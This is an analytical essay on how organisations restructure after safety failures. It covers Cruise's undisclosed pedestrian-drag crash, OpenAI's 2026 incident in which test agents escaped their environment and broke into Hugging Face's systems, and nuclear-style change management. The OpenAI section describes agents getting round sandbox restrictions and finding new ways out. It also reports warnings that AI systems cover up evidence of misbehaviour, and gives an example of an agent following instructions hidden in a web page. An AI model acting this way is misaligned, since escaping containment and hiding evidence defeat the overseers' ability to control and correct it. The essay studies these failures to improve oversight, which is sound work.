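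More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Staff tried to show officials the full video, expecting that it would need no explanation, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody then told the officials what they might have missed. California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

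A review by Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise paid for, did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report, which did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Dozens of people knew the most important fact, but the company's leaders did not make sure that regulators heard it. The clearing view is strongest for a failure to disclose like this one, which did not come from missing knowledge. Replacing a lawyer or lobbyist would not fix the software's mistake after the collision, which was a separate problem.

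### Two cuts at Cruise

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2023. Cruise dismissed nine executives in December, mainly from its legal, government affairs and commercial teams, but said they also included leaders from safety and systems. The dismissals were therefore a fairly good fit for the failure to disclose, though some of those who left may have known a good deal about how the cars failed.

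| When | Who left | Knowledge most at risk (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2023 | The chief executive and nine other executives | What Cruise had told regulators, and which risks its leaders had accepted |
| December 2023 | More than 900 of 3,800 staff, mainly in commercial and corporate jobs | How to run a taxi service with driverless cars |
| Early 2025 | Nearly half of the remaining staff, about 1,000 people | How the driverless system worked and failed |
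| July 2025 | 101 more | Probably the same |

The two later figures come from Transport Topics' *Cruise Cuts 101 Employees as GM Winds Down Robotaxi Program*. About 88 per cent of the staff remaining at the time of the early 2025 cut were in engineering or related roles. That percentage does not show who lost their jobs, but a company with so many technical staff can hardly halve its workforce without losing people who understand its software. The first cut probably threatened the engineers' knowledge much less.

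The totals also suggest that people left between the cuts. Cruise should have had about 2,900 staff after the first cut. If the 1,000 people cut in early 2025 were nearly half the workforce, it had only slightly more than 2,000 by then, so several hundred had left in about a year. Some may have resigned because of the layoffs, as Trevor and Nyberg's findings would suggest, but ordinary turnover without new hiring could have caused a similar fall.

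Commercial staff can have safety knowledge too. Those who answer calls from stranded passengers or send people to recover stopped cars see failures that engineers may know only from logs. That knowledge was less urgent in 2024 because the taxi service was suspended, but it would have mattered again if Cruise had reopened to the public at scale.

### A short restart

In February 2024 Cruise appointed its first chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, who had worked on safety at several self-driving companies. Fortune (2024), which interviewed 11 former Cruise employees and contract workers, reports that GM, which had previously taken a back seat, became closely involved in Cruise's daily work. When an analyst called the handling of the crash "un-GM-like", GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, agreed.

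Cruise returned to the road in stages. In the spring of 2024 its staff drove the cars manually in Phoenix, and later supervised while the cars drove themselves. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Cruise had restarted limited driverless testing in Houston. GM said a return to commercial service would depend on safety and other criteria, and gave no date.

In December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise had resumed driverless testing on such a small scale, and for so short a time, that even a spotless record could not show whether it had become safer. Uber's testing in Pittsburgh had also been too limited to show this, and Cruise had less time than Uber. Kenner was among the executives who left in the 2025 job cuts, a year after his appointment.

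Cruise did restart more slowly than it had expanded earlier. Desai and Madsen's study of rocket launches gives some reason to think that was wise after a serious failure. But regulators had grounded Cruise, and GM was watching it closely, so the caution may have come more from them than from the new executives.

### Crash, cost or competition?

GM had reasons to close Cruise other than the crash and the dismissals. Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, down from $791 million a year earlier, according to Fortune. At the 2024 rate, it would have lost about $1.7 billion a year with almost no service to sell. Michigan Public (2024) reported that GM expected its restructuring to save more than $1 billion.

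Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had also moved ahead while Cruise was off the road. GM cited the growing competition and the time and money needed to expand a robotaxi service. Waymo would be a poor comparison in a study of restructuring because it had avoided a crisis like Cruise's and had a different owner with different finances.

Nobody can tell from this one case how much each of these causes contributed, because they are connected. The crash and the failure to disclose led to the suspension. The suspension cost Cruise its revenue and gave Waymo time to expand, which made the business less attractive to GM. The loss of staff may have slowed Cruise further, but even a full team could not have carried passengers in California without a permit, and it would have cost GM more.

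GM also changed the product from taxis to cars that people own, starting with systems that assist a human driver. Some of Cruise's knowledge was useful for both, such as how software recognises a pedestrian. Other knowledge lost much of its value, such as how to manage a fleet from a control room or recover an empty car from a junction. So when GM let people go in early 2025, it may have judged correctly that it would not need all of their skills for the new product.

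### GM hires some of them back

Within months GM wanted more of those skills. In August 2025 its head of product, Sterling Anderson, told staff he hoped to rehire some former Cruise workers to develop a self-driving car for private owners, according to Claims Journal's *GM Plans Renewed Driverless-Car Push After Cruise Debacle* (2025). The first version would let drivers take their eyes off the road, and a later one would need nobody at the wheel.

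The Information reported that by June 2026 GM had rehired more than 100 people and some senior managers were back in their old roles. Ashraf (2026), in *GM Stock Climbs As Former Cruise Team Reportedly Returns*, adds that they came back from companies such as Uber, the chipmaker Nvidia and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox. GM plans to launch an electric Cadillac in 2028 that will drive itself on highways while the driver looks away.

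GM could have hired other engineers, but it sought out people it had employed before, some of whom must have had good jobs elsewhere. This is fairly strong evidence that their knowledge was valuable. GM probably wanted their familiarity with the code and with one another as well as their general skill. Managers who return to their old roles may also remember who knows what.

However, 100 returners would be only about 5 per cent of the roughly 2,000 people removed in Cruise's announced cuts. The true share may be lower, because some who came back had not lost their jobs in those cuts. Deep News' *General Motors Revamps Autonomous Drive Strategy, Rehires Former Cruise Executives* (2025) gives the example of Ronalee Mann, who left Cruise in April 2024 and joined GM as head of product operations at the end of 2025. GM had also kept some of Cruise's staff throughout. GM's rehiring suggests that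 it cut too many people in certain jobs or changed its plans, but does not show that the whole cut was a mistake.

GM also did not get back exactly what it had lost. If Cruise's people forgot at the rate that Benkard estimated for Lockheed's workers, they would have kept 40 to 48 per cent of their experience after 18 months away. Switching to a different product would further reduce the value of that experience. The estimate is probably too low for engineers who spent the time on similar problems at Nvidia or Zoox, and they may have returned with new ideas. But GM's software and tools had changed in their absence, and they could not have kept up with those changes while working elsewhere.

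The rehiring is much weaker evidence about safety. GM was not running a driverless taxi service while these people were away, so their absence could not have caused crashes in one. GM may have rehired them to finish a product sooner or more cheaply. A good test would compare the new cars' crashes per mile with those of a similar system whose developers had never left, but GM's eyes-off system is not due until 2028.

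Rehiring can also bring back bad habits. Quinn Emanuel mainly criticised how leaders dealt with regulators, which an engineer who builds maps had little to do with. The risk is greater when a senior manager returns to an old role, particularly if that manager helped decide what to disclose. GM would need to know what each returning manager did in October 2023, as well as how good they are at the work.

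The change of product may be temporary. Popa (2026), in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*, reports that Anderson expects GM's work on private cars to converge with robotaxis. If so, GM may one day need the people who knew how to run a driverless fleet, who were among the first to leave.

### Where the knowledge went

The knowledge a company loses can stay in its industry when staff move to other firms. After the Tempe crash, Uber hired Nat Beuse from the federal road safety agency as its safety chief. He moved to Aurora with Uber's unit when Aurora bought it, and became Aurora's chief safety officer in 2023. Kenner had worked at both Uber's unit and Aurora before he joined Cruise. Anderson, who now leads GM's effort, worked on Tesla's Autopilot team and co-founded Aurora. In *GM Is Considering Hiring Back Workers It Just Fired*, Accardi describes GM as relying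 on that experience for its new strategy.

This means the public loses less from a sharp restructuring than it seems from inside one company. An engineer who learned at Cruise how a car can misread a collision may help Zoox avoid the same mistake. The NTSB's detailed report on Tempe also let every developer learn from Uber's crash without hiring anyone. KC and co-authors found that surgeons seemed to learn more from their colleagues' failures than from their own, and something similar could be true of companies.

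But people cannot carry all of it with them, as the results for surgeons in Pennsylvania suggest. Engineers also have to leave confidential code and crash data behind. When a team scatters to three employers, each gains some skilled people but not the team's shared knowledge of who understood which part of the system.

Career moves are also easiest to trace for executives and well-known engineers. The operator who told CityLab he had expected retraining withheld his name to protect his chances of another job. He and his colleagues had spent months watching a self-driving car make mistakes, and had warned managers about their own working conditions. Zoox or Waymo could have learned from that experience, but only by hiring the operators and asking them about it.

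## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams around the Hugging Face incident?

Unlike the crashes on public roads that led Uber and Cruise to restructure, the failure at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began during tests in its own research programme. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July and October, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, reportedly broke up a team that assessed catastrophic risks, paused some training and dismissed three safety staff. The dates and the reasons OpenAI gave do not support treating all of these changes as a single reaction to the break-in.

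### The order of events

The dates of the incident come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the rest comes from press reports and the company's announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees warning signs |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to a related problem, and the tests later resume |
| 10–11 July | News outlets report that the head of safety is leaving and that safety is merging with research |
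| 11 July | The models get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own models, and says so publicly the next day |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands its Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports on the incident |
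| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety staff |
| 29 October | Twenty members of Congress write to OpenAI about the dismissals |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces that outside assessors are starting work inside the company |

OpenAI's merger of its safety teams into research was already under way before the break-in, so it was not a response to it. WIRED reported the merger a day before the models got into Hugging Face's servers and ten days before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The merger still affected how OpenAI handled the incident, because the company was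 changing its head of safety as the incident unfolded.

OpenAI had closed or dispersed safety teams before. In May 2024 it disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI, after both its leaders left. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), closed that October when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) reported his departure. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that early in 2026 the company broke up a third team, for "mission alignment", and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

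None of these closures followed a known accident, so they are not sharp restructurings in the sense used here. They still matter because the risks of reorganising may add up. If safety teams are like the Finnish newspapers, where each change was risky for a while, OpenAI's staff may have been rebuilding their working relationships for much of the two years before the incident. This is a guess based on newspapers, and there is no public data on OpenAI's safety record over those years that could confirm it.

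### The warning in late May

In late May an internal team saw an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) doing things that its test environment was supposed to prevent. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after agents had disrupted a shared internal service. According to OpenAI, the significance of the May observation was "not apparent" to those leading the response. The security team closed the weaknesses it found, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had found new ways out. OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

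One group knew that agents had been getting round their restrictions, and another was deciding whether it was safe to restart the tests. If the leaders had had both pieces of information, they might have asked whether the agents would look for another way out, and kept the tests off until they knew. This was a gap in transactive memory, the shared understanding of who knows what, and it did not depend on anyone leaving the company.

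OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response, and in August it was still reviewing how its processes had contributed. The right remedy depends on why the response was slow. The team in May may have thought the model was just cheating in an ordinary way, which is common in training. In that case it may have seen nothing worth reporting, and a better reporting channel would not have helped. But the channel was the problem if the team did raise the alarm and the message stopped with a manager who never dealt with the security team.

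Other warnings reportedly did reach executives. Months before the break-in, two employees told them that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this from the members of Congress's letter of 29 October, which cited the New York Times. OpenAI's own account confirms part of this, since the company's monitors for models' written reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the break-in.

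If the exchange happened as reported, executives heard the warning and preferred speed, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge. Moving safety staff around does little to change that preference. The clearing view is stronger here than anywhere else in OpenAI's story, because the fault would lie in the priorities of identifiable people. But the account is third-hand, and the executives may have had better reasons than a one-line summary conveys.

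### Would spreading safety work across teams help?

To justify the merger, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". A safety team separate from research may learn of a new model late and have little time to test it. Safety staff who work alongside the people training the model can see odd behaviour as it appears and know which oddities are normal. A leader in charge of both groups can also move people between them without negotiating with another department.

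The case against dispersing a safety team is that each group then sees only its own part. Several weak signs in different places may look harmless until somebody puts them together, which may then be nobody's job. If there are ten groups, each needs only one reliable contact with a central team, but without that team there are 45 pairs of groups that might need to talk to each other. A safety specialist whose manager is responsible for finishing a training run also has a reason to keep doubts quiet, and NASA's centres had a similar lack of independence.

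The two arguments concern different steps in the same process:

chance of a response = chance that somebody notices × chance that a person who can stop the tests finds out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a central safety team notices 40 per cent of warning signs and gets 90 per cent of those to the right person, so 36 per cent of all signs get a response. Staff spread across research teams might notice 70 per cent but pass on only half of those, which gives 35 per cent. Spreading staff out then gains nothing unless the company also improves how they pass warnings on. If they passed on 80 per cent of the signs they noticed, 56 per cent of all signs would get a response.

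Somebody did notice in late May, but the second step failed and the warning went astray. That is the step that dispersal is most likely to make worse, which is a reason to be wary of spreading safety work without a strong central point for incidents. But OpenAI still had a separate head of safety at the time, so the old structure did not prevent the failure. The merger may also not have connected the right people, since it joined safety to research, while the security team handled the response on 5 July.

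OpenAI's changes to its incident response deal more directly with the second step. The company promised clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Automated alerts now go to researchers and security engineers when a monitor flags a model's activity as dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. In November the company also introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page.

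Under the 30-minute rule, somebody has to show that it is safe to keep going, whereas on 5 July somebody would have had to argue for keeping the tests off. The rule's weakness is false alarms, which also led Uber to delay its car's brakes. If most alerts are false, engineers lose hours to pauses and will want to raise the threshold. The alerts also cover only what the monitors can detect. A person who sees something strange that no monitor has flagged, as the team did in May, still needs to know whom to tell and to expect thanks for reporting it.

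### Is there still a Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. On 17 August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for biological and cyber risks, nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

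OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

Both sides describe senior people who each own one kind of risk, so they disagree less than it seems. They differ over whether those people still form a team, which an organisation chart cannot show. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overall view. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain at least could have one, provided that the three leaders compare findings and do not just report upwards separately.

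The difference would show when a risk spans more than one lead's area. For example, the cyber lead might find a new model slightly better at breaking into computers, while the self-improvement lead finds it slightly better at running experiments unsupervised. Neither result passes a limit, but together they might mean that the model could escape from a test and keep working, which is a larger risk than either lead has measured. A team that meets every week to discuss the same model would probably spot this, but three specialists in three departments might not, however able they are.

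The work had already changed hands several times. Aleksander Mądry, its first head, moved to another job in 2024. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". That is one person's opinion, but authority seemed to matter more than headcount at NASA and Boeing, so dividing a team without power may lose little. If OpenAI gave each of the new leaders the right to delay a release, the new arrangement might be stronger than the old one, but neither account shows whether OpenAI did so.

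The reported change came within weeks of the break-in, so its timing fits a sharp restructuring. But the stated motive was to streamline before a share sale, which is an ordinary business reason and not a response to the failure. As with layoffs made to cut costs, there is little reason to expect such a change to remove the cause of the failure.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of who they were. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on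 the safety team.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In a later statement, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, the company wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

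The three gave a different account in a joint letter of 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property, and the letter describes how he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and the IT department never completed her request to remove it.

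More details emerged later in October. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had examined the incident with METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected them of leaking model designs, which they deny. It adds that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may help explain why the company was so worried about secrecy. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them out of habit, and they also delete evidence that might have cleared the sender.

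The two accounts could both be largely true. Someone who briefs an outside investigator often has to judge how much to reveal, and can reveal too much in good faith. Judging this under a just culture means asking what OpenAI's rules allowed, how clearly it had explained them, and whether other staff in the same role had shared similar material. OpenAI has not published the specific findings that would answer these questions. It may have legal reasons, or may want to spare the people concerned, but its remaining staff have to guess the answers.

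Employees' beliefs about the risk of speaking up affect safety, even if the company would never dismiss anyone for it. The three wrote that their former colleagues were "afraid to speak", and Wang said that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next. An employee who cannot tell whether the three lost their jobs for leaking designs or for talking to METR may avoid METR.

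The evidence that this has happened is thin. It comes from three people with a grievance, and nobody has published figures on how many concerns staff raised before and after. Similar complaints also predate the dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the company, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. So even if a survey today found frightened staff, the October dismissals might not be the cause. David Robinson's resignation that week is no better as evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported on 4 October that Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned and criticised OpenAI's reliance on "trial and error". He probably decided to leave before the dismissals, since three days is little time to make that decision and write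 an essay for The Atlantic.

Only three people left, but David and Brachet's ambulance study suggests looking at who they were to judge what knowledge the company lost. Two of them had spent part of the summer reconstructing how the company's worst known incident happened. Much of what they learned is in the reports of 26 August, five weeks before they left, but the reports are less likely to record which leads went nowhere or which colleague could explain a puzzling log. Korbak also knew the people at METR and what they had asked for. OpenAI can replace that knowledge, but his successor will start with less trust on both sides.

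One fear the three had, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or narrow METR's work, has not come true. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, how disputes are settled and the publication of results. Members of Congress had meanwhile taken up the three's case. In a letter, they asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom.

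### A pause that kept the staff

OpenAI's other response was to pause some work and reassign staff, with no dismissals. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, as did many research projects that did not yet meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment (the work of making models do what people intend), and said that the effort had delayed its research at significant cost.

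The incident was only one reason for the pause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also rated a then-unreleased model, Astra, as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous abilities, committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had shown how urgent they were. The pause was the first time the company had halted any development over safety.

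The written rule is an example of organisational memory. People had decided in advance what OpenAI should do at the threshold, and the commitment still applied after some of them had left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four safety and ethics leaders that week who had recently left, among them Heidecke, whose work had included the tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the framework. Whoever does so will need to know why the old limits were set where they were, and the people best able to explain may now work elsewhere. The company's guidelines of 28 September could reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the case for safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning.

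A two-week pause causes little loss of skill. A workforce would lose about 2 per cent of its experience in that time at the rate of forgetting that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, and about 13 per cent even at the disputed rate for the Liberty shipyards. OpenAI's staff also kept working. Those who moved to security work already knew how the training systems behaved, and those who go back to research will know why the new restrictions exist. Dismissing them would have spread that understanding to competitors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later concerns, according to Axios.

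A pause has limits too. It leaves everyone in post, including any executives who told staff the tests had to move fast. If their priorities caused the failure, two weeks of hard work on security will not change what they do at the next deadline. Researchers lent to a safety project may also return to their old work before anyone has learned to maintain what they built. NASA kept its tighter controls for only a few years after Challenger. The members of Congress seemed to have these limits in mind in October, when they said OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place.

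### What data would settle it?

OpenAI tested one of its changes, the new monitors, by replaying records of the incident through them. Constantin reports that the monitors flagged the activity more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is encouraging, as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash was, but it has the same weakness. OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the replay does not show how well they would work on an unfamiliar one.

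A fairer measure would be the number of times models get outside their limits per 1,000 test runs. A raw count could fall simply because OpenAI has paused some of its tests. The rate could still mislead, because OpenAI now requires monitors on far more of its training and testing than before and will probably detect more incidents, as Edmondson's better hospital units did. To make the comparison consistent, OpenAI could run one version of the monitor over stored records from before and after the changes.

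A useful figure for judging the reorganisation is the time between somebody first noticing a problem and somebody with authority stopping the run. In this incident it was about eight weeks, but that is a single case, and it became famous because it went badly. OpenAI could get more data from drills, by planting a harmless warning sign in one team's logs and seeing whether it reaches the people who can halt the tests. It would need about 40 drills under each structure to be fairly sure of detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent in the share of warnings that get through. It can no longer test the structure it had in May, but it could still test the present one before changing it again.

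Settling the Preparedness dispute requires a different record, one that shows how often the people who assess catastrophic risks objected to a release or a training run, and how often their objections changed the decision. If a smaller share of objections changed decisions after July, the new arrangement is weaker, whether or not OpenAI still calls it a team.

The effect of the dismissals would show in the share of incidents that staff choose to report. Suppose monitors find 50 incidents in three months, 20 of which employees had independently reported. If employees reported only 10 of 50 similar incidents after October, they had probably become more reluctant to speak. Because this compares shares, it would not depend on the total number of incidents. Comparing resignations among safety staff with those among other researchers would help show whether the dismissals drove people out.

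The public accounts include none of these figures. When members of Congress first asked about the incident in August, OpenAI referred them to a conference talk, its blog post and the outside reports, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office. Those sources explain how one incident happened, but not how often similar ones occur. The assessors now working inside the company are better placed to collect the missing figures, if they have access to the logs and can interview employees in private. But the assessors include METR, and employees who believe that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR may not want to tell it much.

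## How can an organisation remove bad practice and keep what its people know?

A British nuclear operator that wants to merge its safety teams must first assess how the merger could affect safety. For the most significant changes, it also needs the regulator's agreement and must show that it will control the risks during and after the change. AI companies have no comparable duty, but they could use the same method.

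In 2003 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out steps for managing organisational change at chemical plants, oil rigs and other sites where an accident could be catastrophic. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* gives the example of the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, where fires killed five employees in 1992 while workers were cleaning potentially unstable sludge out of a vessel. A recent reorganisation had left inexperienced team leaders to organise the job and report to an overworked manager. HSE found that companies often analyse changes to their organisation less thoroughly than changes to their equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency warns in *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (2014) that both kinds of change can have major effects on safety.

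### Assessing a change before making it

The assessment starts from a record of how the organisation works now. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004), a consensus of specialists from its member countries, calls this a baseline. The baseline covers the people and structures that keep a plant safe. Some regulators also expect it to identify any safety matter that only one person really understands.

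Managers then map each task to a named person in the new organisation. HSE wants the map to cover paperwork, communication and emergency duties as well as people's main jobs, and to show the skill and time each task needs. Managers can use it to look for tasks that nobody has inherited, people with too much to do, and duties that would require one person to be in two places at once. Staff need to help, because they know how they really do the work. An AI company's organisation chart may list somebody as an evaluator without showing that engineers from three other teams ring her whenever a log looks strange.

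HSE also recommends testing the new arrangement against realistic scenarios, because an organisation with a complete map could still fail in an emergency. For example, an AI company could ask what would happen if a serious alert arrived at 2 a.m. on a Sunday while the head of incident response was on a plane.

Minimum staffing follows from such tests. HSE warns employers not to staff for normal operation only. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task needs one qualified person on call every day, and that each qualified person is unavailable 15 per cent of the time. If n people can do the task and their absences are independent, the chance that nobody is available is

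0.15ⁿ.

A task that only one person is qualified to do has no cover on about 55 days a year. With two qualified people that falls to about eight days, and with three to about one. Real absences cluster around holidays, so the true figures would be worse. Boeing's door team depended on one person. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar gap at Trajectory Labs, which tests AI agents. A manager went on medical leave, and the firm's own report on a test that went wrong in October lists the resulting lapse in oversight.

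HSE separates the risks of the new organisation from the risks of the transition to it. Even a company that is reducing its workforce usually has more work during the transition, because people have to write new procedures and train for new roles. HSE therefore advises companies to make changes in phases and not to cut staff until the preparations are complete. In a sharp restructuring, the cuts usually come first, and the remaining staff have to learn their new jobs while doing them.

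Not every change needs this much work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suggests grading changes by how much harm they could do if managers planned them badly. It also suggests considering the combined effect of a series of small changes, which would matter at OpenAI because it has repeatedly changed its safety teams.

Managers should choose warning signs and start measuring them before the change, or they will have nothing to compare later figures with. HSE suggests overtime and maintenance backlogs, and an AI company might count unread alerts and overdue evaluations. Managers should review the change six months to a year later, since its effects can be slow to appear, and be ready to reverse it. The nuclear guidance lists bringing back retired staff and restoring the old management structure among the possible remedies, though a company that has dismissed people on bad terms may be unable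 to do either.

All of this is expert advice, and the guidance cites no trials comparing companies that followed it with companies that did not. HSE noted a lack of robust, generally accepted methods. The process is also slow. A board that has just learned an executive hid a crash cannot spend two months mapping tasks before it acts, and the nuclear specialists acknowledge that a regulator's involvement can delay changes that would improve safety.

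HSE recommends that large organisations keep a register of who does what for safety, so that they don't have to start afresh with each change. The nuclear guidance also expects operators to have arrangements for covering safety work when somebody leaves unexpectedly. A company with an up-to-date register can remove a dangerous manager and know the same day which tasks need a new owner.

### What to do first after a failure

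After an AI failure, a company has to pause the system, secure the records, interview the people involved, find the causes and decide who leaves. This order makes sense because a pause is easier to undo than a dismissal, and the earlier steps produce the evidence that the later ones need.

An organisation should pause the system after a failure, because every hour of operation may expose more people to the fault, and a mistaken pause usually wastes only time and money. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks without dismissing anyone. The main reason to wait is that people may depend on the system. A hospital that uses a model to pick out urgent scans needs another way of sorting them before it switches the model off. Shutting down a computer can also erase evidence held in its memory, so engineers should copy it first if nobody is in danger.

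**The company should secure its records.** Companies often delete logs automatically after a set time, and developers replace one version of a model with the next. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. The company should also keep messages between managers, because the logs will not show who heard a warning and decided to carry on. In an October 2026 post, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

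A company has little reason to delay here, but it needs to decide how far the search should go. Copying everyone's private messages would take longer and could frighten people who had planned to come forward.

**Interviews with the people involved should start soon after the failure.** Memories fade, colleagues who discuss an event start to remember one another's versions, and staff may resign before anyone has spoken to them. A short delay is worthwhile to settle who will read the answers and whether anyone could be dismissed for them, since people speak more freely when they know this. Somebody who has just seen a user come to harm may also need a day to recover. The interviews should still come before any layoffs are announced, because a dismissed employee has little reason to help and may have a lawyer who advises silence.

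The organisation needs to find the causes of the failure. Regulators and other developers need to know quickly whether similar systems are dangerous, but early explanations are often wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI models, notes that when researchers have looked closely at a model's alarming behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations. Even then, staff may still be at fault for giving the model too much access.

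*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of incidents into three types, and the type affects who is responsible. Suppose an agent emails customer records to a stranger. If its training taught it to ignore limits, the cause is system-related, and the head of training might be responsible. If the instruction was hidden in a web page the agent read, the cause is contextual, and the fault could lie with whoever connected the agent to the web. If the agent misunderstood an ambiguous request, the cause is cognitive, and the fault could lie with whoever let it send email without confirmation. A board that dismisses the head of training in the first week is guessing which of these happened.

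**Deciding who leaves.** Delay does harm at this stage too. Victims want an answer, regulators may not trust the company until it has removed certain people, and employees who fear for their jobs start looking for others. HSE notes that responsible companies try to keep such uncertainty short. Leaders can also use a long investigation to wait until everyone has lost interest. A company could limit this harm by announcing when it will decide and who will make the decisions, while still waiting to decide until it knows what caused the failure.

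### When somebody has to go at once

The order should change if someone is destroying or hiding evidence, or still creating danger. An executive who can delete messages should lose access to them that day, and a manager who keeps overriding safety checks should lose the power to do so.

Taking away somebody's access and authority does not require dismissal. The company can put the person on paid leave and require them to answer questions, which preserves their knowledge of what happened. Let p be the chance that the person really is a danger, H the harm from leaving them in place during the inquiry, and K the cost of sidelining them wrongly. Sidelining is the better choice when

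p > K / (H + K).

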